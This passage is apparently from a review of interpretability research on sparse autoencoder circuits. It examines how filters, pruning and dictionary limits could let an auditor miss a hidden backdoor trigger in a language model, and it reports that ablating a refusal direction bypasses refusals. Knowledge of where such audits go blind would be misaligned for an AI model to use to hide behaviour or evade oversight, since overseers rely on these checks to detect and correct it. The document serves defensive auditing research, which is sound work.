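With retraining, both classifiers did about as well on profession as classifiers trained on the balanced data, which scored 93.0% and 95.0%. Removing the same number of random latents had almost no effect. A simpler method, which classifies biographies by their similarity to 20 keywords such as "hospital" and "tenure", scored 83.3% on Pythia and 90.2% on Gemma. On Gemma, this was better than SHIFT without retraining but worse than SHIFT with retraining.

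SHIFT doesn't need labelled examples that separate gender from profession, and the person inspecting the latents doesn't need to know in advance what the unwanted signal is. This could be useful for AI safety. Marks and colleagues mention the worry that a model's training data may not distinguish desirable behaviour from behaviour that wins an overseer's approval. If the two have different latents and both sets are active in the data, a person might be able to tell them apart by inspection.

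But SHIFT's success depends on the unwanted signal being active in the training biographies. Names and pronouns in the biographies activate the gender latents, so those latents can receive scores. Suppose the classifier also had a hidden rule to answer "professor" whenever a biography contained a certain phrase, and the phrase appeared in none of the training biographies. The latent for the phrase would get no score, so it would not be among the 67 latents inspected. The classifier could then pass the balanced test and still have the hidden rule.

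Even a high score doesn't guarantee that someone will judge a latent. Some latents in Gemma respond mainly to the marker at the start of the text and can have large effects on the output. The researchers couldn't interpret these latents, so they excluded them from the inspection and left them in the model.

### Letting the text choose the behaviour

Researchers can rely less on their own choice of prompts by collecting prompts automatically. Marks and colleagues took text from The Pile, a large public collection, and grouped passages that Pythia-70M seemed to process in similar ways. They then computed a circuit for each group, which gave them thousands of circuits for behaviours nobody had specified.

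Some groups contained more than one mechanism. In one group, the model always predicted the word "to", but in two different ways. Some latents responded to words that an infinitive can follow directly, as in "They were excited to", and others responded to an object that comes before the infinitive, as in "They asked us to". A single circuit for the whole group contained both mechanisms, so a circuit that explains a dataset may not describe what happens on any one prompt.

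This procedure covers far more behaviours than a hand-written template, but its filter makes it poorly suited to finding hidden ones. The researchers kept only tokens that the model predicted correctly with a probability of at least about 74% or 90%, depending on the experiment. They also removed cases where the model could repeat an earlier pair of words. The groups therefore describe successful predictions of ordinary text. A backdoor usually makes a model produce output that ordinary text would not contain, so its effects would rarely pass this filter even if the trigger appeared in the collection.

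### How much circuits vary within a task

A circuit for a dataset is most useful if the model handles all the dataset's prompts in roughly the same way. Li and Subramani tested this on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, identifying who receives something, questions about object colours, and two sets of school science questions. They used five models with two to four billion parameters, 1,000 examples per task to find circuits, and another 200 to test them.

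They measured consistency as the share of an individual example's circuit that also belongs to the circuit for the whole task. To measure specificity, they compared the damage to a task from removing its own circuit with the damage from removing the other tasks' circuits. If the circuit is specific, removing it should do much more damage to its own task than removing the others does.

The results depended on the size of the units. When the units were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the median consistency across prompts was 88.6%, because almost every task uses these large units. For the same reason, the circuits were barely specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. When the units were individual neurons, this difference rose to 29.4 points, but consistency fell to the roughly 4% mentioned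 earlier.

Latents might have combined the advantages of both, since each is supposed to represent one thing. Li and Subramani tested this on Gemma-2-2B, using SAEs with 425,984 latents in total. On each example, only the 10,700 to 31,100 latents (2.5% to 7.3%) whose activation differed between the paired prompts received a score. The formula therefore excluded more than 92% of the latents on every example before the researchers set any threshold.

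Latents behaved much more like neurons than like large components. Their consistency averaged 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons in the same model, and ranged from 41% for addition to between 2% and 5% for Boolean logic and the science questions. When the researchers required a task circuit's latents to appear in three quarters of the individual circuits instead of half, consistency was at most 8.4% on every task. A dictionary four times as large did not improve consistency on the three tasks where they tried it.

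A shared circuit can be misleading. In the task of identifying who receives something, the circuit had 256 latents, and removing all of them left the model's accuracy at 100%. When the researchers instead scored latents on each example and removed the highest-scoring tenth of them, the log probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20. A fall of 12 makes the name about 160,000 times less likely. They concluded that the shared latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that determine the name differ from example to example.

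The comparison is not entirely fair, because a tenth of the scored latents is at least about 1,000, several times the 256 in the shared circuit, and removing more latents should do more damage. But this doesn't explain why removing the shared latents had no effect on accuracy. Requiring latents to appear in many examples selected what the prompts had in common, which was apparently not what the model needed to answer correctly. Marks and colleagues average effects instead of counting appearances, so their method could keep a latent with a very large effect on a minority of prompts.

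The scoring method also makes a large difference, and in one comparison it changed the circuit more than the task did. Li and Subramani estimated effects with two methods and measured the overlap between the resulting circuits as the number of units in both divided by the number in either. For circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, while one of the methods gave circuits for two different tasks with an overlap of 0.56.

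### An important latent missing from familiar prompts

Averaging can exclude an important latent even when the input is ordinary. In one experiment, researchers used 5,000 prompts to ask Gemma 2B for the first letter of a word. The answer was always "E", and each prompt began with a few solved examples. For each latent in one layer, they multiplied its activation by the gradient of the model's preference for "E" over the other letters.

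Two latents had estimated effects that, averaged over all the prompts, were about ten times as large as any other latent's. A researcher looking for a very small circuit would probably keep these two and ablate the rest. But on about 20% of the prompts (roughly 1,000), a different latent had the largest effect. One of these prompts was a question about "Env".

The researchers also measured the cosine similarity between the missing latents and the two main ones. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The missing latent had a similarity above 0.025 with either main latent in only 6% of the failures, compared with nearly a quarter of latents in general. An auditor who searched only for directions similar to those in the circuit would therefore have missed most of these latents.

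This small experiment covers one layer and one task. It relies on gradient estimates and assumes the circuit keeps only two latents. A larger circuit would include some of the latents this one leaves out. Still, those latents were active in the dataset, so an inactivity filter would have kept them. They were also important on their own prompts, but they ranked far below the top two in the average over the full dataset. To find them, a researcher would have to look at effects on individual prompts as well as the average.

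### Different words, one mechanism

The best evidence that a circuit is more than just a reflection of its dataset, despite what these findings might suggest, comes from Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026). In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, they kept a task the same, changed only how common its words were, and found that circuits can look different without working differently.

Their main task was copying. A prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again. The model should predict the target, because it followed those five words before. The researchers divided words into bands by how often they appear in the model's training text, and drew each prompt's words from a single band. They used only lowercase words and matched word lengths across the bands, so that case and length wouldn't affect the comparison.

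They tested four bands and a control condition that mixed words in proportion to their frequency. For each of five Pythia models, they generated three datasets per condition and extracted a circuit from each, which gave 75 circuits. The extraction algorithm tests the connections between attention heads and MLP blocks one at a time, and removes a connection if doing so barely changes the output.

The table below gives the overlap between the connections in two circuits. It also gives transfer efficiency, which measures how much the connections found in only one condition help in the others. The researchers added these connections to the core shared by all five conditions and measured the gain in accuracy. Transfer efficiency is the average gain on the other conditions divided by the gain on the condition the connections came from. A value of 100% means that the connections help the other conditions,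 on average, as much as their own.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92.6% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96.4% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97.0% |

Circuits from two datasets in the same band differ almost as much as circuits from different bands, which often look quite different. In Pythia-1.4B, the overlap is 0.385 within a band and 0.366 across bands. Only 1% of the connections specific to one condition appeared in all three of its circuits. Yet these unstable connections helped nearly as much on other bands as on their own, while the same number of random connections helped very little.

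Several other tests support Makou and colleagues' description of a single mechanism. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuit's accuracy. The researchers also replaced the model's internal activations on a prompt from one band with those from a prompt in another. In the same models, the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time, almost the same rate as when both prompts came from one band. The shared connections included the usual copying mechanism, in which some attention heads record which word came before each word, and others use this record to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and repeat the word that followed it.

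They attribute this to redundancy. The model has several routes for the same computation, and the algorithm needs to keep only enough of them to perform it. Small differences in the data can affect which ones it keeps. On this view, two different circuits may both be correct, but neither includes every connection the model could use.

A common way of scoring circuits can hide such omissions. When testing a circuit, many researchers keep every outgoing connection from its components, including those the algorithm removed, which can make an incomplete circuit appear faithful. Makou and colleagues found that this raised the accuracy of the core shared by all five conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points.

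Transfer was sometimes asymmetrical. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on more common words, but circuits from the two more common bands were only 71.7% accurate on rarer words. The researchers attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. The direction of the asymmetry isn't a general rule, since it reversed in four of the five models in a smaller replication on subject-verb agreement. The main result also held there, with a transfer efficiency between 94% and 99% for the three bands that the researchers could match by word length.

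### What range of inputs the reply covers

The copying experiment covers a fairly narrow range of inputs. Each band spans about a 3.5-fold range of word frequency, so the four bands together span roughly 150-fold. The researchers examined an even rarer band separately because it had only 97 suitable words. All the prompts had the same format and length, and all the models were from one family. Most importantly, the right answer always came from the same rule. The experiment shows that a circuit can carry over to less common words when the model's task stays the same, whereas a trigger changes what the model does.

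The units are also too large to show whether pruning would miss a latent. A connection from an MLP block carries the block's whole output, including the contribution of any trigger latent inside it. A circuit of such connections can therefore include the trigger latent's contribution even if nobody has identified the latent, so a successful transfer test doesn't show that a circuit of latents would have kept it. Makou and colleagues leave open whether their result holds for latents. It may not, because large components were highly consistent in Li and Subramani's tests too, but latents were not.

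Makou and colleagues also built a case in which the mechanism did change, to check that their tests could detect it. They trained small models on prompts that began with one of two cue tokens. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and after the other it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Two prompts that differed only in the cue could have different right answers, much as a trigger phrase can change a model's response to an otherwise ordinary request.

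Seven of ten models learned both rules. In six of these, separate ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and the memorised table relied on MLP blocks. The average overlap was 0.789 between circuits from the same cue and 0.211 between circuits from different cues. On a test with two possible answers, a circuit scored 99.9% on its own cue but only 57.7% on the other. The connections specific to one cue gave no benefit on the other. The researchers could discover this because they knew both cues and had prompts for each. With prompts for only one, they would have extracted a circuit with nearly perfect accuracy and had no sign that the other rule existed.

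## What filters and caps left out in published studies

To measure how much a selection rule leaves out, researchers need a baseline. Some studies compare two ways of choosing latents on the same prompts, some use models with known circuits, and one traces nearly every latent in a layer. None involves a hidden trigger, so they measure omissions on familiar inputs, where selection should work best.

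### Ranking by activation and ranking by effect

Chen and colleagues ran the most direct test of an activation cap. They used cross-layer transcoders, in which each latent can write to several later layers, with 425,984 latents for Gemma-2-2B and 524,288 for Llama-3.2-1B. An average prompt produces about 5,190 nonzero latent activations in Gemma and 4,188 in Llama, counting a latent once for each token on which it fires. The researchers kept between 50 and 800 of these activations per prompt.

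Their simplest rule kept the largest activations. Because an inactive latent has an activation of zero, this rule is an inactivity filter and an activation cap in one. Their own method, feature attribution patching (FAP), ranks activations by estimated effect instead. It extends the gradient estimate of the indirect effect to latents that write to several later layers, so latent f at token t gets the score

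S(f, t) = Σₛ (Δa · Wₛ)ᵀ gₛ

Here Δa is the difference in the latent's activation between two contrasting prompts, Wₛ is the vector that one unit of activation adds at a later point s in the model, and gₛ is the gradient of the output measure at that point.

The researchers then had the model predict the next word using only the selected activations, and measured the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. The divergence is zero if both models give every word the same probability. If the original model were certain of the right name, a divergence of 1.18 would mean the pruned model gave that name a probability of about 31%, and 0.52 would mean about 59%. The table shows Gemma's average divergence on the task of working out who receives something.

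| Rule for choosing activations | 50 kept | 100 kept | 200 kept | 400 kept | 800 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest activation | 1.29 | 1.25 | 1.18 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Measured effect of changing one latent | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Estimated effect (FAP) | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| FAP with synergy | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

Keeping the 800 largest activations was hardly better than keeping the top 100 by estimated effect. The gap was much smaller on a second task, completing a Python function's documentation. With 200 activations, the divergence in Gemma was 0.43 for the largest activations and 0.30 for those selected by FAP. With 50, the values were 0.43 and 0.41. The loss from an activation cap therefore depends heavily on the task.

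Changing latents one at a time worked well only for the smallest circuits. In Gemma, an average of only 185 activations per prompt had any measurable effect on their own, so the ranking beyond that point was effectively random. Chen and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since other latents can compensate for the one that changed. An auditor who discards every latent with no effect of its own may therefore discard latents that matter as a group. The method also took about 200 hours on one GPU for 2,000 prompts, compared with about 24 for FAP.

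Even with the better ranking, the faithfulness of Gemma circuits with 200 activations averaged only 0.55. The standard deviation was 0.46, so the circuits reproduced the model's behavior far better on some prompts than on others. Faithfulness reached 0.90 with 800 activations, but the researchers consider circuits with 400 or more too large for people to follow easily.

Their cost figures also suggest that an audit could prune less than an ordinary study does. They estimate that describing one latent and checking the description costs about $0.0235. With a limit of 100 activations per prompt, 2,000 prompts produced about 4,000 different latents in Gemma, which would cost $94 to describe and check. The whole dictionary would cost about $10,000, a modest expense for an audit of a widely used model, and later studies could reuse the descriptions. Larger models may need much larger dictionaries,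 though, and a latent that never fires in the available text still couldn't be described at all.

### Rescuing latents just below the cut-off

Scoring latents individually can miss those that matter mainly in combination. Chen and colleagues' correction, FAP-Synergy, keeps the latents with clearly high scores and re-examines those near the cut-off. For each borderline latent b, the researchers sample eight high-scoring partners and calculate

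synergy(b, c) = M(b and c) − M(b) − M(c)

where c is a partner and M is how much of the original output they recover with the latents in brackets. If b alone recovers 0.1, c alone 0.3 and the pair 0.6, the synergy is 0.2. They take the median over the eight partners, scale it, and replace any negative value with zero. They then add three times the result to the latent's original score and rank the borderline latents again. The size of the circuit stays the same, so every rescued latent displaces another.

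One rescued latent in Llama responds to tokens beginning with J, such as "Java" and "Jacob". Its own score was slightly too low, but it strengthened a later latent for given names. It had negative synergy with a latent specific to "Jacob", probably because the two carry overlapping information.

With 50 activations, FAP-Synergy reduced the divergence in Gemma from 0.91 to 0.82, about the level that ordinary FAP reached with 75. The improvement was only 0.01 with 100 activations and disappeared with 200. The FAP-Synergy circuit with 50 activations still lacked a latent that responds to "and" between two names, as in "Arthur and Ruby", although both versions of FAP kept it with 100.

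An auditor can't rely on this procedure to recover a trigger latent, because a latent that is inactive on both prompts has an individual score of zero and zero synergy with every partner.

The median is also a problem for active latents. Suppose a borderline latent has a large effect when combined with one partner and no synergy with any other. At most one of the eight sampled partners can be that partner, so the median is zero. The procedure favours latents that work with many others, so it could miss a trigger that requires two specific conditions, which may depend on a single pair of latents.

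All these scores come from the task prompts. The researchers acknowledge that aggressive pruning might hide subtle, distributed computations, and advise treating the results as approximations rather than complete descriptions.

### Missed connections in circuits with a known answer

Researchers can detect a connection that every ranking misses only if they know the correct circuit. Yin and colleagues tested their regression method, CircuitLasso, on InterpBench, a collection of partly synthetic transformers with known circuits. They compared it with edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates each connection's effect from gradients, and EAP-ig, which uses integrated gradients. The table gives averages over 16 synthetic models.

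| Method | Missed connections | False connections | Misses as a share of errors | True connections found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 1.90 | 0.44 | 81% | 40% |
| EAP-ig | 1.65 | 0.54 | 75% | 49% |
| EAP | 2.23 | 0.85 | 72% | 30% |

For each of the three methods, most errors were missed connections, and even the best method found only about half of the true connections in an average circuit. The usual score on this benchmark, the number of missed plus false connections, does little to discourage omissions. The 16 circuits have only 53 connections in total, so returning an empty circuit every time would average 3.3 errors, hardly more than EAP's 3.1.

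Yin and colleagues argue that false connections are generally a bigger problem in practice than missed ones. This is reasonable if the aim is a readable explanation, because each false connection suggests a mechanism that doesn't exist. An auditor looking for rare dangers has more reason to accept false connections, because one more ablation can often rule them out, while a missed connection leaves nothing to check.

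These models are small, and the units were model components such as attention heads rather than latents, so the percentages may not apply to circuits of latents. The researchers also applied CircuitLasso to latents in GPT-2 small, but they first averaged each latent's activation over all the tokens in a sentence. In "Kiss himself.", the latent for words ending in "-self" has an activation of 1.5254 on one of five tokens, so the regression receives 0.3051. In "This list includes my name on itself.", the latent's activation is almost the same, 1.5277, but the average over nine tokens is 0.1697. If the latent activated this strongly on one token in a 1,000-token transcript, the average would be about 0.0015.

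The researchers rescale each latent's values before fitting the regression, so small averages aren't a disadvantage in themselves. But rescaling can't recover which token the latent fired on, and it doesn't remove the difference between short and long sentences. It also leaves rare latents at a disadvantage.

Suppose a latent is equally active on k sentences and inactive on the rest, and raises a later latent's activation by ε on each of the k sentences. After rescaling, its value is 1/√k on those sentences. Its total association with the later latent is then

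k · (1/√k) · ε = √k · ε

If no other latent is involved, the regression keeps a connection with an effect of size ε on k sentences only when √k · ε exceeds λ, the strength of the penalty on nonzero coefficients. An effect on 400 sentences therefore counts 20 times as much as an equally large effect on one. A latent that fires in a single sentence can still enter the circuit, but only with a far stronger effect than a common latent would need.

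### Tracing almost every latent in a layer

Two studies of Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells, offer another way to measure the loss, because the second skipped most of the selection used in the first. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) ablated 30 latents in each of four layers, choosing those with the strongest links to known biology. The later *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* covers all 4,065 latents in layer 5 with a firing rate of at least 0.1%. It reports 1,393,850 connections, compared with 52,116 in the earlier study, and argues that choosing latents by their biological annotations had introduced a systematic bias.

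The 27-fold difference is misleading. The later paper attributes the 52,116 connections to 30 latents, but according to the earlier paper they came from all 120 latents in the four layers. Kendiukhov lists 41,684 connections for the 30 latents in layer 5. The earlier paper's totals are also inconsistent, since its counts for the four layers add up to 164,872, not 52,116. The two runs differed in other ways too.

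| Layer 5 | Selective run | Exhaustive run |
|---|---|---|
| Latents ablated | 30 | 4,065 |
| Cells per latent | 200 | 20 |
| Later layers measured | 12 | 3 |
| Total connections | 41,684 | 1,393,850 |
| Connections per latent to layer 6 | 191 | 171 |
| Connections per latent to layer 17 | 62 | 63 |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because they cover the same later layers. An average latent had about as many connections as a well-annotated one. The exhaustive run found more connections mainly because it covered 135 times as many latents, with little sign that the selective run picked unusual ones.

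The smaller number of cells also makes the exhaustive run noisier. A connection counts if the later latent changes by more than half a standard deviation on average, and in the same direction in more than 70% of cells. Normally distributed noise would pass the first condition about 4% of the time with 20 cells and almost never with 200. The second condition removes some of these false connections, but probably not all.

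The evidence about highly connected latents, or hubs, doesn't establish a bias either. Eight of the top 20 hubs (40%) had no biological annotation, but 46% of all 4,065 latents also had none, so 20 latents chosen at random would include about nine without one. If anything, hubs were slightly more likely than other latents to be annotated.

The result shows that annotation is a poor guide to importance, at least if importance means the number of connections. An auditor who examined only latents with a recognisable meaning would skip eight of the 20 most connected. A small random sample would also miss most hubs. Only 72 latents had more than 1,000 connections, and a random sample of 30 latents would include 0.5 of them on average.

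The exhaustive run still had both a cap and a filter. Its SAE has 4,608 latents in the layer but allows only the 32 strongest to be active on each token. The firing-rate cut-off then removed 543 latents, or 12% of the dictionary. Even if all 543 fired just below the cut-off, they would contribute only about 0.54 of the 32 activations on an average token, or 1.7%, but a trigger latent would be among them.

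Both runs used K562 cells, a laboratory line of leukaemia cells, and Kendiukhov's earlier experiments show how much the choice of cells matters. He applied one set of SAEs to 200 K562 cells and to 200 immune, kidney and lung cells. A latent in layer 0 had an average of 236 connections to layer 5 for the K562 cells but only 75 for the others. Yet the share of connections between biologically related latents, a measure of quality, was almost identical, at 68.8% and 68.5%.

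### Why removing latents can hide a combination

Another experiment in the exhaustive study seems to contradict the case for FAP-Synergy. For eight groups of three latents, the researcher compared the effect of ablating all three together with the sum of their separate effects. The joint effect was smaller than the sum in 94.1% of 5,000 cases and larger in 0.14%. The paper concludes that the model has no logical gates that need several of these latents at once.

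This doesn't follow, because ablating latents and restoring them give opposite results for an AND gate. Suppose a later latent has an activation of 1 if A and B are both active, and 0 otherwise. Ablating either A or B lowers it by 1, but ablating both also lowers it by only 1, which is half the sum of the separate effects. Chen and colleagues' synergy test starts with both latents missing. Restoring either one alone has no effect, while restoring both raises the later latent by 1, so the synergy is positive.

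A gate that needs both latents would therefore produce a joint ablation effect below the sum of the individual effects. Redundancy in the usual sense, where either latent is enough, would produce a joint effect above the sum, because ablating one would do nothing and ablating both would do a lot. The Geneformer results may have other explanations, such as latents with overlapping information, but they don't rule out mechanisms that need a combination. An auditor looking for such mechanisms should test adding latents in combination as well as removing them.

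### Minimum counts in studies of individual latents

Researchers who evaluate single latents have a practical reason to exclude rare ones, because they need examples of each latent firing. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) studied how reliably a latent fires on texts similar to those known to activate it. For each latent, they collected 15 examples, asked a language model to write ten similar texts, and measured the share of the new texts that activated the latent.

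One study excluded any latent with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens. The hypothetical trigger latent would fire 0.2 times on average in a sample of that size.

For a second filter, the researchers shortened each example to the activating token and the ten tokens on either side, and kept a latent only if it still fired on at least 90% of its shortened examples. Without this filter, a latent might fail the test only because the new texts were too short. But the filter also removes latents that depend on longer contexts, such as one that responds to an instruction much earlier in a conversation.

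Together, the two filters excluded 51% of the latents in Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 65,000 latents and 79% in those with about a million. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is biased towards common and simple latents and could miss important rare ones. This may be acceptable for a study of typical latents, but an auditor can learn little from its averages about the excluded latents, which make up most of a large dictionary.

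The latents that passed the filters were not always reliable. In the million-latent dictionary that the researchers examined most closely, 1,347 latents had high interpretability scores. Of these, 82 fired on at most half of the similar texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Poorly written test texts don't seem to be the main reason for these failures. Human judges rated 79% of a sample of the texts that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of real examples.

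A filter can also remove an important latent when the auditor has chosen suitable prompts, because the latent may fire on only some of the prompts that contain its concept. Suppose it fires on 20% of them, and the auditor's dataset includes three. If the firings are independent, the chance that the latent doesn't fire on any of the three is 0.8³, or about 51%.

A minimum count also makes sense for measures of how latents relate to one another. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) examines whether SAEs for images learn general latents, such as one for tennis, and more specific ones, such as one for tennis rackets. One of its scores is the share of images activating the specific latent that also activate the general one. If the specific latent fires on no images, this score is undefined, and if it fires on only one, the score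 can only be 0 or 1.

They found that absorption often undermines these hierarchies. In absorption, the general latent fires weakly or not at all when the specific one fires, even though the general concept is present. Filtering can make the consequences worse. Suppose the coding assistant's dictionary has a common latent for insecure code and a rare one for insecure code after the trigger phrase. If the rare latent absorbs the common one, the common latent does not fire on the triggered prompts. An auditor who has filtered out the rare latent then has no latent that marks the code on those prompts as insecure.

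## Concepts the dictionary never learned

The worked example assumed that the dictionary had a latent for the trigger phrase, but the dictionary may not have one. An SAE has a fixed number of latents, and training tends to use them for whatever reduces the loss most on the training text. A rare concept can therefore have no latent of its own, and relaxing the filter can't restore a latent that the SAE never learned.

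### Rare concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) measured how rare a concept can be before a dictionary misses it. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. Claude could list all the London boroughs when asked, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary.

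To look for a concept, the researchers gave the model a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents most active on the last token. A language model described each latent, and a person judged whether any description was specifically about the concept. Because the search considered only five latents, it would miss a relevant one that ranked sixth, so the dictionary may cover somewhat more than 60% of the boroughs.

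The researchers then chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Elements mentioned often almost always had a latent, while those mentioned rarely or not at all did not. Larger dictionaries covered rarer concepts.

The researchers called a latent live if it fired at least once on a sample of 10 million tokens, and dead otherwise. A concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The last column of the table applies this rule to each dictionary.

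| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Live | Approximate frequency for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | one in 1 million |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | one in 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | one in 12 million |

The largest dictionary had 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but reached concepts only about 11 times rarer, because most of the extra latents were dead. Some of the live ones also represented finer versions of concepts that the smaller dictionaries already had. For example, San Francisco had one latent in the smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. Templeton and colleagues expect that a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to include a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens.

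By this rule, a trigger phrase that occurs once in ten million tokens would have a slightly better than even chance of getting a latent in the largest dictionary and a much smaller chance in the other two. But the rule comes from ordinary words, and the loss depends on more than frequency. If an SAE omits a concept that occurs on a share p of tokens and has size a in the activations, the average squared error rises by roughly p · a². A concept that is a hundred times rarer but ten times larger therefore adds about the same error. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, observed a tendency for SAEs to learn features of larger magnitude. A rare trigger with a large effect on the activations might therefore get a latent, if it occurs in the training text.

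A combination of latents can also represent a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a latent for large non-capital cities and a latent for New York State could identify together. The information isn't necessarily lost, but this doesn't help an auditor much, because each latent looks ordinary and the danger comes from their combination, as in the earlier example of the year and the client.

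### Dead on a sample of ten million tokens

In this study, a latent is dead if its count is zero. The trigger latent from the worked example fires on one token in 10 million. If its firings are independent, it has a 37% (1/e) chance of never firing in a sample of 10 million tokens. By the rule of three, a latent that never fires in that sample could still have a firing rate as high as once in 3.3 million tokens.

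The largest dictionary had about 22 million dead latents. Most of them probably represent nothing, since Templeton and colleagues expected improvements in training to reduce their number. Some could be rare latents that did not fire in the sample. An auditor who deletes the dead latents to save memory is also applying an inactivity filter, before anyone has chosen an analysis dataset.

### Refusal in web text and in conversations

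The kind of training text can matter, as well as the size of the dictionary. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this on a chat model's refusal of harmful requests. They started from a known "refusal direction", the model's average activation at the end of harmful instructions minus its average at the end of harmless ones. Removing this direction from the activations makes the model much less likely to refuse. A good dictionary should be able to express this direction with a few latents.

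The researchers trained two SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on 400 million tokens with identical settings. One used data from The Pile, which the researchers describe as web text, and the other used LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots.

The two SAEs differed moderately on the usual measures. On conversations, the web-text SAE explained 75.4% of the variance in the model's activations and the chat SAE explained 81.2%. But it took more than 32 latents from the web-text SAE to reconstruct the refusal direction better than a single latent from the chat SAE did.

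The latents also had different meanings. The two that contributed most in the chat SAE fired at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. In the web-text SAE, the top latent often fired at the end of the assistant's answers, and the second fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The web-text latent closest to the refusal direction seemed to represent mentions of harm in general, and often fired on words such as "bomb". The researchers tested the effect of removing individual latents' directions from the model, using 100 harmful instructions. Removing the closest chat latent's direction bypassed refusals more effectively than removing the closest web-text latent's, and slightly more effectively than removing the refusal direction itself.

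For reconstructing the refusal direction, the choice of training text mattered more than the choice of model. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on conversations reconstructed the direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on web text, even though the base model is an earlier version without chat training.

Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in The Pile for an SAE with about 32,000 latents to learn one for them. Pruning would make this worse. If the web-text SAE spreads refusal over dozens of latents, each one probably has only a small effect, and a circuit that keeps only the strongest few will lose part of the refusal mechanism even though every latent involved is active.

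This preliminary study used one very small model, one SAE design, and one SAE per dataset, so some of the difference could come from chance in training. Still, it shows that an overall reconstruction score is a poor guide to how well an SAE captures a particular concept.

### Detecting harmful intent on unfamiliar prompts

A larger test a few months later was less encouraging about chat data as a remedy. *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., March 2025) describes experiments that contributed to Google DeepMind's decision to move away from fundamental SAE research. The researchers tested whether latents could help detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those used to build the detector.

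The standard tool for this is a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation. The researchers compared it with probes that used only one or a few latents. They expected the latent probes to generalise better, because a probe with few inputs is less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

The experiment used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests with ordinary instructions. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to stop the model refusing. Others were made harmless by changing the task, for example to counting the words in a harmful text. The 3,850 unfamiliar test prompts came from other datasets and used new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks, such as repeating a text in capitals.

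The metric was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The linear probe reached 1.0 on familiar prompts and more than 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single latent could separate even the training prompts well. A probe with about 20 latents fitted the training prompts and worked on familiar test prompts, but was distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

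The original SAEs had not been trained on real chat responses, so Smith and colleagues continued training them on conversations. This closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data worked about as well. Neither resetting some latents to make room for new concepts nor adding the probes' training prompts to the SAEs' training text made much difference. The researchers warn that their measurements may have been too noisy to distinguish these variants.

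A further experiment showed that the SAEs had lost relevant information. The researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of the activation itself. The table shows how much this lowered the probe's performance.

| SAE | Familiar test prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After chat training | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss was hardly visible on familiar prompts, so an auditor who tested the reconstruction only on those would conclude that almost nothing was missing. On unfamiliar prompts, chat training repaired only about a fifth of the loss. In a circuit, the lost information would be in the error nodes.

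It isn't clear why the latents did worse. Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, that the SAEs may learn the relevant concepts badly or miss some of them, or that latents may represent accidental patterns just as well as the real signal. They think several of these are probably true. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* studied whether a question is answerable instead, and also found that linear probes beat latents on familiar kinds of question. On unfamiliar kinds, the latents performed inconsistently.

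These results matter most for concepts that an auditor can already name. A linear probe needs labelled examples of harm, so it can't find a problem that nobody has thought to label. Latents can reveal such problems, as they did in this study. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which led the researchers to notice that only the harmless examples contained questions. They corrected the data, which probably improved the linear probe too.

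### One neuron with two explanations

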